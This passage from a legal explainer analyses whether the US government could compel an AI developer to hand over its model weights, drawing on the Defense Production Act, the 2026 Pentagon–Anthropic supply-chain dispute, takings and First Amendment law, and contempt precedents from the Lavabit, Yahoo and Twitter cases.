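The developer's best reply is that the original DPA had a separate part, Title II, that let the president requisition property. Congress let it expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Congress would not have needed Title II if the Title I power to allocate materials already included taking a company's property and keeping it. A court should therefore hesitate to find that power in Title I more than 70 years after Title II expired.

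This argument seems strong enough to defeat an order for raw weights if the company has never supplied them to anyone. A court would probably uphold an order to supply a model on terms close to those the developer already offers some customers. But no court has decided either question, and judges often defer to the president on national defense.

Timing would also be a problem for the developer. Rozenshtein expected a company to comply with a DPA order under protest and ask a court to suspend it within days. A judge can restore contract terms, but a developer that handed over its weights and won a week later would have to rely on the government to delete every copy.

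### Is the act still in force?

Most of the DPA's powers, including the power to compel companies, expire unless Congress renews them. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) gives the expiry date as September 30, 2026. A stopgap funding law has since moved that date to December 11, 2026, according to the law's text in the Congressional Record (2026). President Trump signed the law on September 2, as GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported.

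The Defense Production Act was still available in October, when Trump used it to increase oil production (Jeyaretnam, 2026, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*). As of December 5, it was due to expire in six days.

Congress will probably renew the Defense Production Act. Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least 53 renewals since 1950 and at least two lapses in the last 40 years, including one in October and November 2025. In April, a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would extend the act to 2031 and let the president use the Title I priority powers only to address a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. The president declares national emergencies, so this limit might not restrain a determined administration for long, but the government would at least have to name the emergency for which it needed the weights.

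### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The threat of February 2026 grew out of a contract negotiation. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms let military customers use Claude for purposes such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

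That fall, the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on its GenAI.mil platform and told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance laws didn't account for what AI could do. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers if it preferred. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

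Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government didn't dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it didn't, the Pentagon would declare the company a supply chain risk and stop it from working with any federal agency or anyone affiliated with the Pentagon. Or it might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide its services without the restrictions.

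Rozenshtein pointed out at the time that the two threats were hard to reconcile, because one treated Anthropic's technology as a danger to the military and the other treated it as essential to it. But Hegseth didn't need a consistent legal theory to put pressure on the company. Other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Rozenshtein noted that a credible threat might be enough without an order.

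Amodei refused on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

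Anthropic received a formal letter on March 4 designating it a supply chain risk. That morning, Emil Michael, the official who had written the Pentagon's case against Anthropic, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that the two sides were "very close here". There is no public sign that the government issued a DPA order.

### Two lawsuits with opposite results

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. Anthropic (2026) explained in its brief to the appeals court in Washington that each law was a separate basis for excluding the company.

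| | Federal trial court, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on suppliers to national security systems | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, from a 2018 act on supply chain security |
| First ruling | March 26: the judge suspended the designation | April 8: the judges declined to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | August 27: Anthropic won on most claims | September 25: the Pentagon won, 2–1 |

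In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic didn't meet the legal definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns adversaries who might sabotage a system. The government had first warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. By August it had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, and it relied mainly on its distrust of the company. Lin treated the DPA threat as evidence that Hegseth didn't believe Anthropic was a saboteur.

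The D.C. Circuit was less sympathetic to Anthropic from the start. In April, the three judges who would later decide the case refused to suspend the second designation, in an order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In September, two of them found "ample support" for the designation, according to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that weighing the risks of a new technology was part of Hegseth's job and that Hegseth had not violated the 2018 act or the Constitution, according to the summary of the opinion in Krumins and Ligon's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

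Because the cases concern different laws, both rulings can stand, and Anthropic's win in San Francisco doesn't lift the exclusion that the D.C. Circuit upheld. On October 13, Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take it, because it has reversed three major pro-government rulings since 2018. Three cases in eight years is weak evidence, though the dissent makes a rehearing more likely than usual.

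### Did the Pentagon ever demand the weights?

There is no public evidence that the Pentagon asked for Claude's weights. Hegseth's announcement demanded "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models", which could describe a demand for weights. But he was talking about access for every lawful purpose, and according to the court, the two sides were exchanging drafts of contract terms.

The Pentagon also had little need for the weights. Claude already ran on systems that Anthropic couldn't reach, and the company had no technical means of enforcing its restrictions or even seeing how the military used the model. The only obstacle was the contract, which didn't let the Pentagon use the model for everything. In the Lavabit case, by contrast, the FBI had a court's permission to collect the target's metadata but couldn't read the traffic.

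A developer that places its model on someone else's servers has given up much of its power to refuse government demands. If the government wanted to copy or retrain the model, it might be able to order the contractor hosting it to help. The developer would have to rely on its contract, on any encryption that kept the weights from the contractor, and on the courts.

The dispute with the Pentagon is still the best evidence of how an American government might pursue an AI developer. The government used its power as a customer, which requires far less legal support than demanding property. Even Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

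### Could the president take the weights without a statute?

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the president had no power to do this without authority from Congress, even in wartime.

The opinion mentions two statutes that let a president take property under certain conditions. The government told the justices that the first, Title II of the DPA, was too slow and cumbersome for the emergency, and Congress let it expire the following year. The second, in the Selective Service Act of 1948, is still law. It lets the president order goods for the armed forces and take over the plant of a company that refuses to supply them. But it covers only articles that Congress has authorized for the armed forces alone,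 which doesn't describe a general-purpose AI model. The "plant" would also be hard to identify, since many developers rent their computers from cloud companies.

*Youngstown* would make it hard for a president to seize weights by executive order. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in an influential concurring opinion that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress. The steel companies in that 1952 case could show that Congress had considered letting the president seize plants in labor disputes and had decided against it. An AI developer could show that Congress once gave the president a general power to requisition property for defense and then let it lapse. That is weaker evidence, because letting a law expire isn't the same as rejecting it, but it would still make it harder for the government to claim that Congress had silently agreed.

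The Supreme Court took less than two months to decide *Youngstown*, and Truman then returned the steel mills. A court couldn't undo a seizure of weights as easily, because someone could keep a copy without being detected. The developer would need a judge to stop the seizure before it happened.

### What would the government have to pay?

The Fifth Amendment allows the government to take private property for public use if it pays "just compensation". Weights are trade secrets, information that is valuable because competitors don't have it, so they would probably qualify as property.

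The main precedent is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency its research on the safety of its pesticides before it could sell them. The agency wanted to use that research when it considered competitors' applications, and to publish some of it. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property under the Fifth Amendment if state law protects them. It explained that the right to exclude others is central to a trade secret, and that an owner who has to let others use the secret loses the property.

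Monsanto's right to claim compensation depended on when it had submitted the research. From 1972 to 1978, the law guaranteed that such research would be kept confidential, so using or disclosing it could be a taking. From 1978, the law set out how the agency might use the research, so companies could know the terms before submitting it. The Court reasoned that a company that submitted its research anyway had accepted those terms in exchange for permission to sell pesticides.

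A developer that gave up its weights under a DPA order or a seizure would resemble Monsanto in the earlier period. Its claim might be even stronger, because Monsanto submitted its research to get something in return. The developer would also have a good claim if the government promised to keep the weights secret and then shared them with a rival.

The amount of compensation is harder to predict. Courts measure it by what the owner loses, not what the government gains. If the government kept its copy secure and used it only for its own work, the developer could still sell access to everyone else and would mainly lose the fees the government would otherwise have paid. If the copy leaked, the developer could lose most of the model's value. A court that set the price soon after the surrender would have to guess how likely a leak was.

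In Monsanto, the Court also said that a company generally can't get an order stopping a taking for public use if it can sue for compensation afterwards. The Fifth Amendment would therefore help a developer get paid, but it wouldn't help much with keeping the weights. It also doesn't protect people outside the company who might be harmed if the wrong people obtained the model.

### Taking control of the company

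A government could avoid a dispute over the weights by taking over the developer. Porcaro (2026) argues in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* that this might be surprisingly cheap.

Porcaro starts with a hypothetical company that has 100 million shares worth $2 each. The government could take all of them for $200 million, or take 51 percent for $102 million and still control the company. At many technology companies, though, a few special shares carry most of the votes. Anthropic's plan for selling its stock to the public in November 2026 was an extreme example. One Class T share, held by a trust, appoints a majority of the board, and one Class F share, held by a company that the founders own, carries 50.1 percent of the voting power. Neither share carries a claim on the company's profits.

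If the government took just those two shares, it would control a company that was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. It could replace the board, and the new board could hand over the weights voluntarily. Porcaro suggests that the government would owe more than zero for two shares with no economic value, but possibly far less than $1.4 trillion. The other shareholders' claim might be weak, because they would still own their stock and Anthropic had warned them that the trust might act against their financial interests.

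The legal argument is clever, but the discount is doubtful. Buyers of a whole public company commonly pay 20 or 30 percent above the market price for control. If a court valued control of Anthropic that way, the two shares would cost $280 billion to $420 billion. The government would answer that nobody could buy these shares on the open market and that their owners had no right to profit from them. No court seems to have settled how to price shares like these.

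Porcaro acknowledges that shareholders would sue, that engineers might leave, and that a president acting alone would face the *Youngstown* problem. Congress would have to authorize the takeover, and if it was willing to do that, it could instead authorize the government to take just the weights, which would cost less and leave the company running. Taking control of the company makes more sense for a government that wants to direct its future research, since a copy of today's weights soon becomes outdated.

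### Does the First Amendment protect weights?

A developer might argue that making it surrender weights is compelled speech. American courts have accepted that computer code can be speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. Apple argued in 2016 that making it write and sign software for the FBI would be compelled speech, but the case ended before any court ruled on the point.

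The First Amendment argument is weaker for weights than for source code. An adjustable training process produces weights, and their main use is to make a machine work. Nobody writes them or reads them to learn what the developer thinks. The Supreme Court recognized in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that some choices companies make in programming algorithms to select content are protected expression, though Rozenshtein notes that several justices doubted how far that principle goes. A developer could argue that it makes similar choices when it trains a model to refuse some requests.

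Even if weights are expression, a demand for a copy doesn't make the developer say anything new. Courts regularly order people to produce letters, diaries and manuscripts, all of which are plainly speech. The First Amendment argument is much stronger against forced retraining, because the developer's staff would have to build values the company rejects into the model. If the government took the weights and did the retraining itself, the company would have little to object to except the use of its name, which the government could avoid by renaming the model.

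Retaliation is a more promising argument. The government can't punish someone for criticizing it, even by using a power it otherwise has. Lin ruled for Anthropic partly on this basis, citing officials' weak security explanation and their public attacks on the company's "arrogance". A developer could make the same argument if a demand for its weights followed a public quarrel. But the developer would lose if the government showed that it needed the model and would have demanded it anyway, and the D.C. Circuit's ruling suggests that some judges will accept a national security explanation more readily than Lin did.

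### Inspection instead of surrender

In civil lawsuits, especially patent cases, one side's experts often need to study the other side's secret software, and courts have developed a way to let them do so without giving them the software. Under the model order that the federal court in Northern California uses for patent cases, the owner puts its source code on a secured computer with no internet connection, usually in its lawyers' office. The other side's experts can search the code there but can't copy it to a disk. They can ask for printouts of limited portions, and they must agree to keep everything confidential.

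The same approach could work for weights. Federal rules already let a party in a civil suit "inspect, copy, test, or sample" relevant electronic files, and let a judge limit this access to protect trade secrets. A judge could order a developer to run its model on an isolated machine, with its ordinary safeguards on or off, so that the other side's experts could test it without the weights leaving the building. The experts could also examine the calculations inside the model, which they can't see through the service that customers use.

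AI companies have used similar arrangements for training data. When The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI let the newspaper's experts search its training data on machines the company controlled. In November 2024, the Times complained that OpenAI's engineers had erased some of the experts' work. OpenAI blamed a settings change that the newspaper had requested. Whoever was right, experts who work on the other side's machines depend on that side to preserve their work.

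Judge Hilton saw the same difficulty in Levison's offer to collect the target's metadata. For weights, part of the difficulty has a technical solution. The developer could record a fingerprint of each model's weights when it released the model, using the same kind of hash that Apple uses to sign software. Inspectors could then check that the weights on the test machine had the same fingerprint. They would still need evidence that customers had been using those weights, which an attestation from the developer's hardware could provide.

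When the weights are evidence, inspection is almost always better than surrender, but it wouldn't satisfy a government that wanted to run or retrain the model itself. A developer resisting an order should press officials to explain why they need the weights, because their answer would quickly show the court whether inspection was enough.

### The White House accord

The federal arrangements of fall 2026 rely on outside checks and don't appear to give the government any weights. On September 29, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls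 are due by January 31, 2027.

Depending on the standards, the auditors may need some supervised access to weights. But the companies will hire the auditors, and an auditor who studies a model on a developer's machines doesn't give the government a copy. The accord is voluntary, so it gives officials no new power to demand one.

That could change if the government attached conditions to something developers need, such as a license to train larger models or a major contract. A developer that agreed to deposit its weights in return would, like Monsanto after 1978, have accepted known terms for a benefit, so it would find it hard to claim compensation later.

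## Could an AI developer refuse or close as Levison did?

An AI developer could do as Levison did, but it would protect less. Levison gave the FBI Lavabit's keys and closed the service the same day, so the FBI had almost no new traffic to decrypt with them. A developer that surrendered its weights and closed would still have handed over a working model.

A company that doesn't want to obey an order for its weights has five main options, and it can combine some of them.

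| Response | What it could achieve | What it costs | Who has tried it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge the order before the deadline | A narrower order or none, and a record for appeal | Lawyers' fees, often at a few days' notice | Lavabit, Apple, Yahoo |
| Comply under protest | No penalties while the case continues | The government has the weights even if the company later wins | Yahoo |
| Refuse and appeal the contempt finding | The company keeps the weights for as long as it can hold out | Growing fines, and possibly jail for executives | Lavabit and Twitter, for a few days each |
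| Close the service | No new user data | The business, while the weights survive | Lavabit |
| Destroy the weights | Nobody gets the model | The company's main asset, and possibly long prison sentences | No known case |

### Asking a court to wait

The first option, which is almost always worth taking, is for the company to ask the judge to cancel or narrow the order and to suspend it in the meantime (a "stay"). Without a stay, the deadline still applies. Justia's *United States of America v. Bright et al*, a 2008 order about tax summonses, lists four factors for a stay during an appeal, starting with whether the applicant has made a strong showing that it will win. The others are usually whether the applicant would suffer irreparable harm without a stay, whether a stay would harm anyone else, and what the public interest requires.

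A developer would have a strong argument about irreparable harm, since nobody can recall a copied model. It would have more trouble showing that it was likely to win, because the law is unsettled. The government would also argue that national security couldn't wait.

Yahoo lost its request for a stay this way in 2008. The government had ordered the company to help with surveillance of people abroad without individual warrants. Yahoo challenged the orders in the secret Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which ruled against it on April 25. According to ZwillGen's *Highlights from the Newly Declassified FISCR Documents* (2014), written by the lawyers who represented Yahoo, they couldn't look at the ruling until April 29 and weren't allowed to take notes. The lawyers received a copy on May 5, and the government wanted to know that day whether Yahoo would comply.

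Yahoo asked for a stay instead. In a declaration that Yahoo wasn't allowed to see, the director of national intelligence told the court that a stay "could cause great harm to the United States". Judge Walton refused the stay on May 9, according to Georgetown Law.

### Complying under protest

Yahoo's lawyers received Walton's order on May 12. Two days later, Yahoo (2014) reported to the court that it had started surveillance on the government's priority accounts on May 12 and had since added the rest of the list. It continued its appeal and lost in August.

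This was a sensible compromise for surveillance. If Yahoo had won, it could have stopped handing over data, and the government would have had about three months of data instead of years. A developer that surrendered its model weights couldn't limit the loss this way, because the government would have all of them on the first day.

Even so, Rozenshtein expected a company to respond to a DPA order this way, because the act makes refusal a crime. As a compromise, a developer in that position could offer to deposit an encrypted copy of the weights with the court and keep the 32-byte key until a judge had ruled. This would assure the government that nobody could destroy the model, and the developer that nobody could run it. No court seems to have tried this with weights, and a government that said it needed the model immediately would object.

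### How fast can fines grow?

Refusing to comply is sometimes the only way to get an appeal. The Supreme Court said in *United States v. Ryan* (1971) that someone who objects to a subpoena generally can't appeal until they have disobeyed it and a judge has held them in contempt. A Defense Production Act order would come from the executive branch, so a developer could sue to block it without first being held in contempt.

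A judge can set civil contempt fines at whatever level seems likely to make a company comply, taking its resources into account. Lavabit's fine of $5,000 a day was a lot for one man with a small business, but a large AI developer would barely notice it.

The government sought a much larger fine against Yahoo, according to the Department of Justice's *Government's Motion for an Order of Civil Contempt* (2014). The fine would be at least $250,000 a day, doubling each successive week, if the court refused a stay and Yahoo didn't begin to comply within 24 hours. Yahoo complied, so the court never imposed the fine.

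The first week would have cost 7 × $250,000 = $1.75 million, the second $3.5 million, and the third $7 million. Because the weekly cost doubles, the total after *n* weeks would have been $1.75 million × (2ⁿ − 1), which is about $1.79 billion after ten weeks.

| Time in contempt | Total at Lavabit's rate | Total at the rate sought from Yahoo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | $35,000 | $1.75 million |
| 4 weeks | $140,000 | $26.25 million |
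| 10 weeks | $350,000 | $1.79 billion |
| 20 weeks | $700,000 | $1.84 trillion |

In a report carried by the NZ Herald, the Washington Post calculated that the fine would have reached $7.2 billion, Yahoo's entire 2008 revenue, by about the twelfth week. If Yahoo had refused until its appeal ended in August, it would have owed more than $40 billion.

A developer worth $1.4 trillion, the valuation Anthropic was aiming for when it planned its share sale, could afford ten weeks at this rate. It would owe more than its entire value by the end of the twentieth week, and Lavabit's appeal took over eight months.

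A court imposed a doubling fine on Twitter in 2023. The special counsel investigating Donald Trump had a warrant for data from Trump's account, and Twitter missed the January 27 deadline. On February 7, after checking that Twitter could comply by 5 p.m. that day, a judge made that the new deadline and set a fine of $50,000 a day, doubling every day. Twitter was three days late and owed $350,000 ($50,000 + $100,000 + $200,000), an amount Lavabit's fine would have taken ten weeks to reach.

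Twitter pointed out on appeal that after about a month it would have owed more than the world's annual economic output. The fines would have totaled about $107 trillion after 31 days. The D.C. Circuit (2023) agreed that such a schedule is "unusual and generally would be improper without an upper limit". But it upheld the fine because Twitter never objected to the formula in the trial court and because $350,000 was not unreasonable for a company valued at $40 billion.

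So a developer that objected promptly would probably get a cap on its fines. The cap might still be high, though the fines the D.C. Circuit cited for comparison were modest: $50,000 a day for a state-owned corporation and for banks worth billions, and $25,000 a day for a company with annual profits of $190 million. A developer could pay fines of that size for years, and a judge who realized this would look for other ways to pressure it.

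### Jail and criminal charges

One of those ways is to jail the executives who decide whether the company complies, since a judge can't jail the company itself. A man who refused to unlock two encrypted hard drives in Pennsylvania spent more than four years in jail for civil contempt before the Third Circuit ruled in 2020 that a federal statute limited his confinement to 18 months.

Criminal contempt, unlike civil contempt, punishes past disobedience, so obeying later doesn't erase the offense. The federal statute sets no maximum sentence, but a defendant who faces more than six months in prison has a right to a jury. In *United States v. United Mine Workers* (1947), the Supreme Court held that a criminal contempt conviction can stand even if the order was wrong. Civil fines meant to force compliance are normally canceled if the order is overturned.

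Willfully disobeying an order under Title I of the DPA can bring a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. An AI company could easily pay the fine, but the prospect of prison would matter to its chief executive. The government can also ask a court to enforce the order, and further refusal would then be contempt, with fines that could grow.

### Could the developer delete the model?

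Deleting the weights would be quick. If every copy is encrypted, the developer only has to erase the data key and any backups of it. Deletion would also be the most dangerous choice for the people involved.

Under federal law, destroying a record or "tangible object" to obstruct a federal investigation or a matter before a federal agency carries up to 20 years in prison. The statute also covers destruction "in contemplation of" such a matter, so a developer that deleted its weights after hearing that an order was coming might still violate it. Destroying property to prevent the government from seizing it is a separate crime that carries up to five years.

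In *Yates v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court read the first of these laws narrowly. A fishing captain had undersized fish thrown overboard after an inspector told him to keep them. The Court decided that a fish was not a "tangible object" under the law, which covered only objects used to record or preserve information. A drive containing model weights is plainly such an object.

Prosecutors would still have to prove intent. A developer that retires an old model on its usual schedule, when no order is expected, hasn't obstructed anything. The same goes for a developer that builds its systems so that nobody, including its own staff, can extract the weights. A company that wants to be unable to comply has to arrange this well before anyone asks.

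### Closing leaves the file behind

Lavabit's closure worked because the FBI wanted data that didn't exist yet. A model's weights already exist as a file, and shutting down the service that runs the model doesn't change that file.

Closing wouldn't cancel the order either. The people who controlled the company would still have to obey it. If the company went bankrupt, a trustee would take charge of its property, probably including the weights. The trustee would have no duty to follow the founders' principles and would sell the weights to pay creditors, and the government could bid for them.

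A cloud company may also have a copy of the model on its machines, and officials could serve an order on that host. The host would have less reason to fight, since the model isn't its product and the host may have large government contracts. The DPA also protects companies from liability for damages that result from obeying an order under the act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. A host that complied could use this as a defense if the developer sued.

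In a criminal investigation, prosecutors might also be able to use the Stored Communications Act to get a developer's files from its cloud provider. A developer that rents storage is the provider's customer, so prosecutors could argue that its files are customer data. They would still need a warrant and probable cause. Under Justice Department guidance from 2017, prosecutors should ask a business for its own data before going to its cloud provider, unless this would compromise the investigation. If the developer had just threatened to delete everything, they would have a reason to go straight to the provider.

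If prosecutors took a developer's weights from a cloud host, the developer might not find out, because a court could forbid the host to tell it. In the Twitter case, a court order barred the company for 180 days from telling Trump about the warrant for his account. Twitter offered to tell only one of his representatives, who would keep it secret, but the D.C. Circuit thought this was unworkable because a judge would have had to assess whether the representative could be trusted. It also held that the trial judge could enforce the warrant before deciding whether the gag was lawful.

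If the developer found out in time, it might be able to appeal without anyone being held in contempt. In *Perlman v. United States* (1918), the Supreme Court let an inventor appeal an order for exhibits held by a court clerk, since the clerk was unlikely to go to jail to protect the inventor's interests. Some courts now limit this exception to claims of privilege, so a developer couldn't count on it. Encryption is more reliable, because if the host holds only the encrypted file and the developer keeps the key on its own hardware, the government has to go to the developer for the key.

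### One owner or a whole company

Levison could close Lavabit in a day because he owned it and didn't need anyone's approval. When he refused to surrender the keys, the government had no one else to get them from.

A large developer's directors have legal duties to the company. They can spend its money on a serious legal challenge. In Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, directors who deliberately make a company break the law violate their duty of loyalty, even if they think doing so benefits the company. Some AI companies are public benefit corporations, whose directors can weigh a public purpose against profit, but that doesn't permit them to defy a court.

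If several engineers can authorize decryption, a judge could order any of them to do it, and the company's refusal would last only until one of them agreed. Employees could also refuse or resign when the company wanted to comply, but this would probably only delay the company.

A listed company that refuses can also face conflicting disclosure rules. The Washington Post noted that securities law would have required Yahoo to tell its shareholders about a large fine, while secrecy rules barred it from revealing the case. A developer that sells to the government can also lose that business without breaking any law, as Anthropic did when it refused the Pentagon's terms in 2026.

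### Would a richer company do better?

A large developer would have experienced lawyers on the first day, whereas Levison spent the early weeks looking for a lawyer. The developer could also attract public attention and call members of Congress. These advantages matter most when the demand is public, as the demand on Apple was.

Size and specialist lawyers help a company less when the case is secret. Yahoo had both, but it started to comply on the day it received the order and couldn't tell the public about the fight for six years. Its lawyers still won an important point when both secret courts rejected the government's argument that Yahoo had no right to object on behalf of its users' Fourth Amendment rights. According to ZwillGen, Congress later wrote the right to challenge these orders into law. A company with worse lawyers might have lost the case without winning anything that would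 help the next company.

There is also a good argument against letting a company make the final decision. Officials might need a model's weights to investigate a serious attack, or to keep a vital system working after its developer collapsed. The Justice Department defended its treatment of Yahoo by saying that it sought fines only after the company had lost in court and still refused to comply. The *Statement by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence* notes that the appeals court found the surveillance constitutional and that the law's replacement added more safeguards. Rozenshtein, writing about military AI, thinks that Congress should set the rules, not the Pentagon or Anthropic.

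This seems right once a court has heard both sides and the company has lost its appeal, but much less convincing before then. The government asked for fines against Yahoo while the appeal was still pending and relied on evidence that Yahoo couldn't answer. With surveillance, a later ruling could at least have stopped the collection. If a developer has to give up its weights before an appeals court rules, it may get only money from winning the appeal.

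### What belongs in the first filing

Lavabit lost its appeal because it hadn't raised its main argument in the trial court. Twitter, though better funded, made the same mistake. It argued on appeal that the judge had misapplied the law on gag orders, but it hadn't said so until its reply brief, which was too late. It also forfeited a proposal to show Trump part of the warrant, and its failure to object to a fine that kept doubling helped the government keep the resulting $350,000.

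A developer therefore has to put every objection in its first written response, even those that seem unlikely to succeed:

- **Authority:** why each law the government cites doesn't cover weights. If the order rests on two laws, defeating one isn't enough.
- **Constitutional claims:** including compensation, and retaliation if the demand followed a public dispute.
- **Burden:** the harm to the company and to outsiders if the copy leaks, with evidence.
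- **Alternatives:** a specific offer, such as an inspection on the developer's premises, with a date by which it could start.
- **Penalties:** a request for a cap on any fine.
- **Timing:** a request for a stay or, failing that, for the court to hold an encrypted copy.

It should also raise practical questions before the deadline. Twitter waited until afterwards to ask what parts of the warrant meant, and the court treated this as a sign that Twitter hadn't been trying to comply. Twitter later paid its fine on condition that the court hold the money until the appeal was over, which meant the appeals court could still rule on the fine.

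The 24 hours that Hilton gave Lavabit is too little time to write all this from scratch. A developer that expects such an order needs to have most of the filing drafted already, along with sworn statements from its engineers about where the weights are and who can decrypt them.
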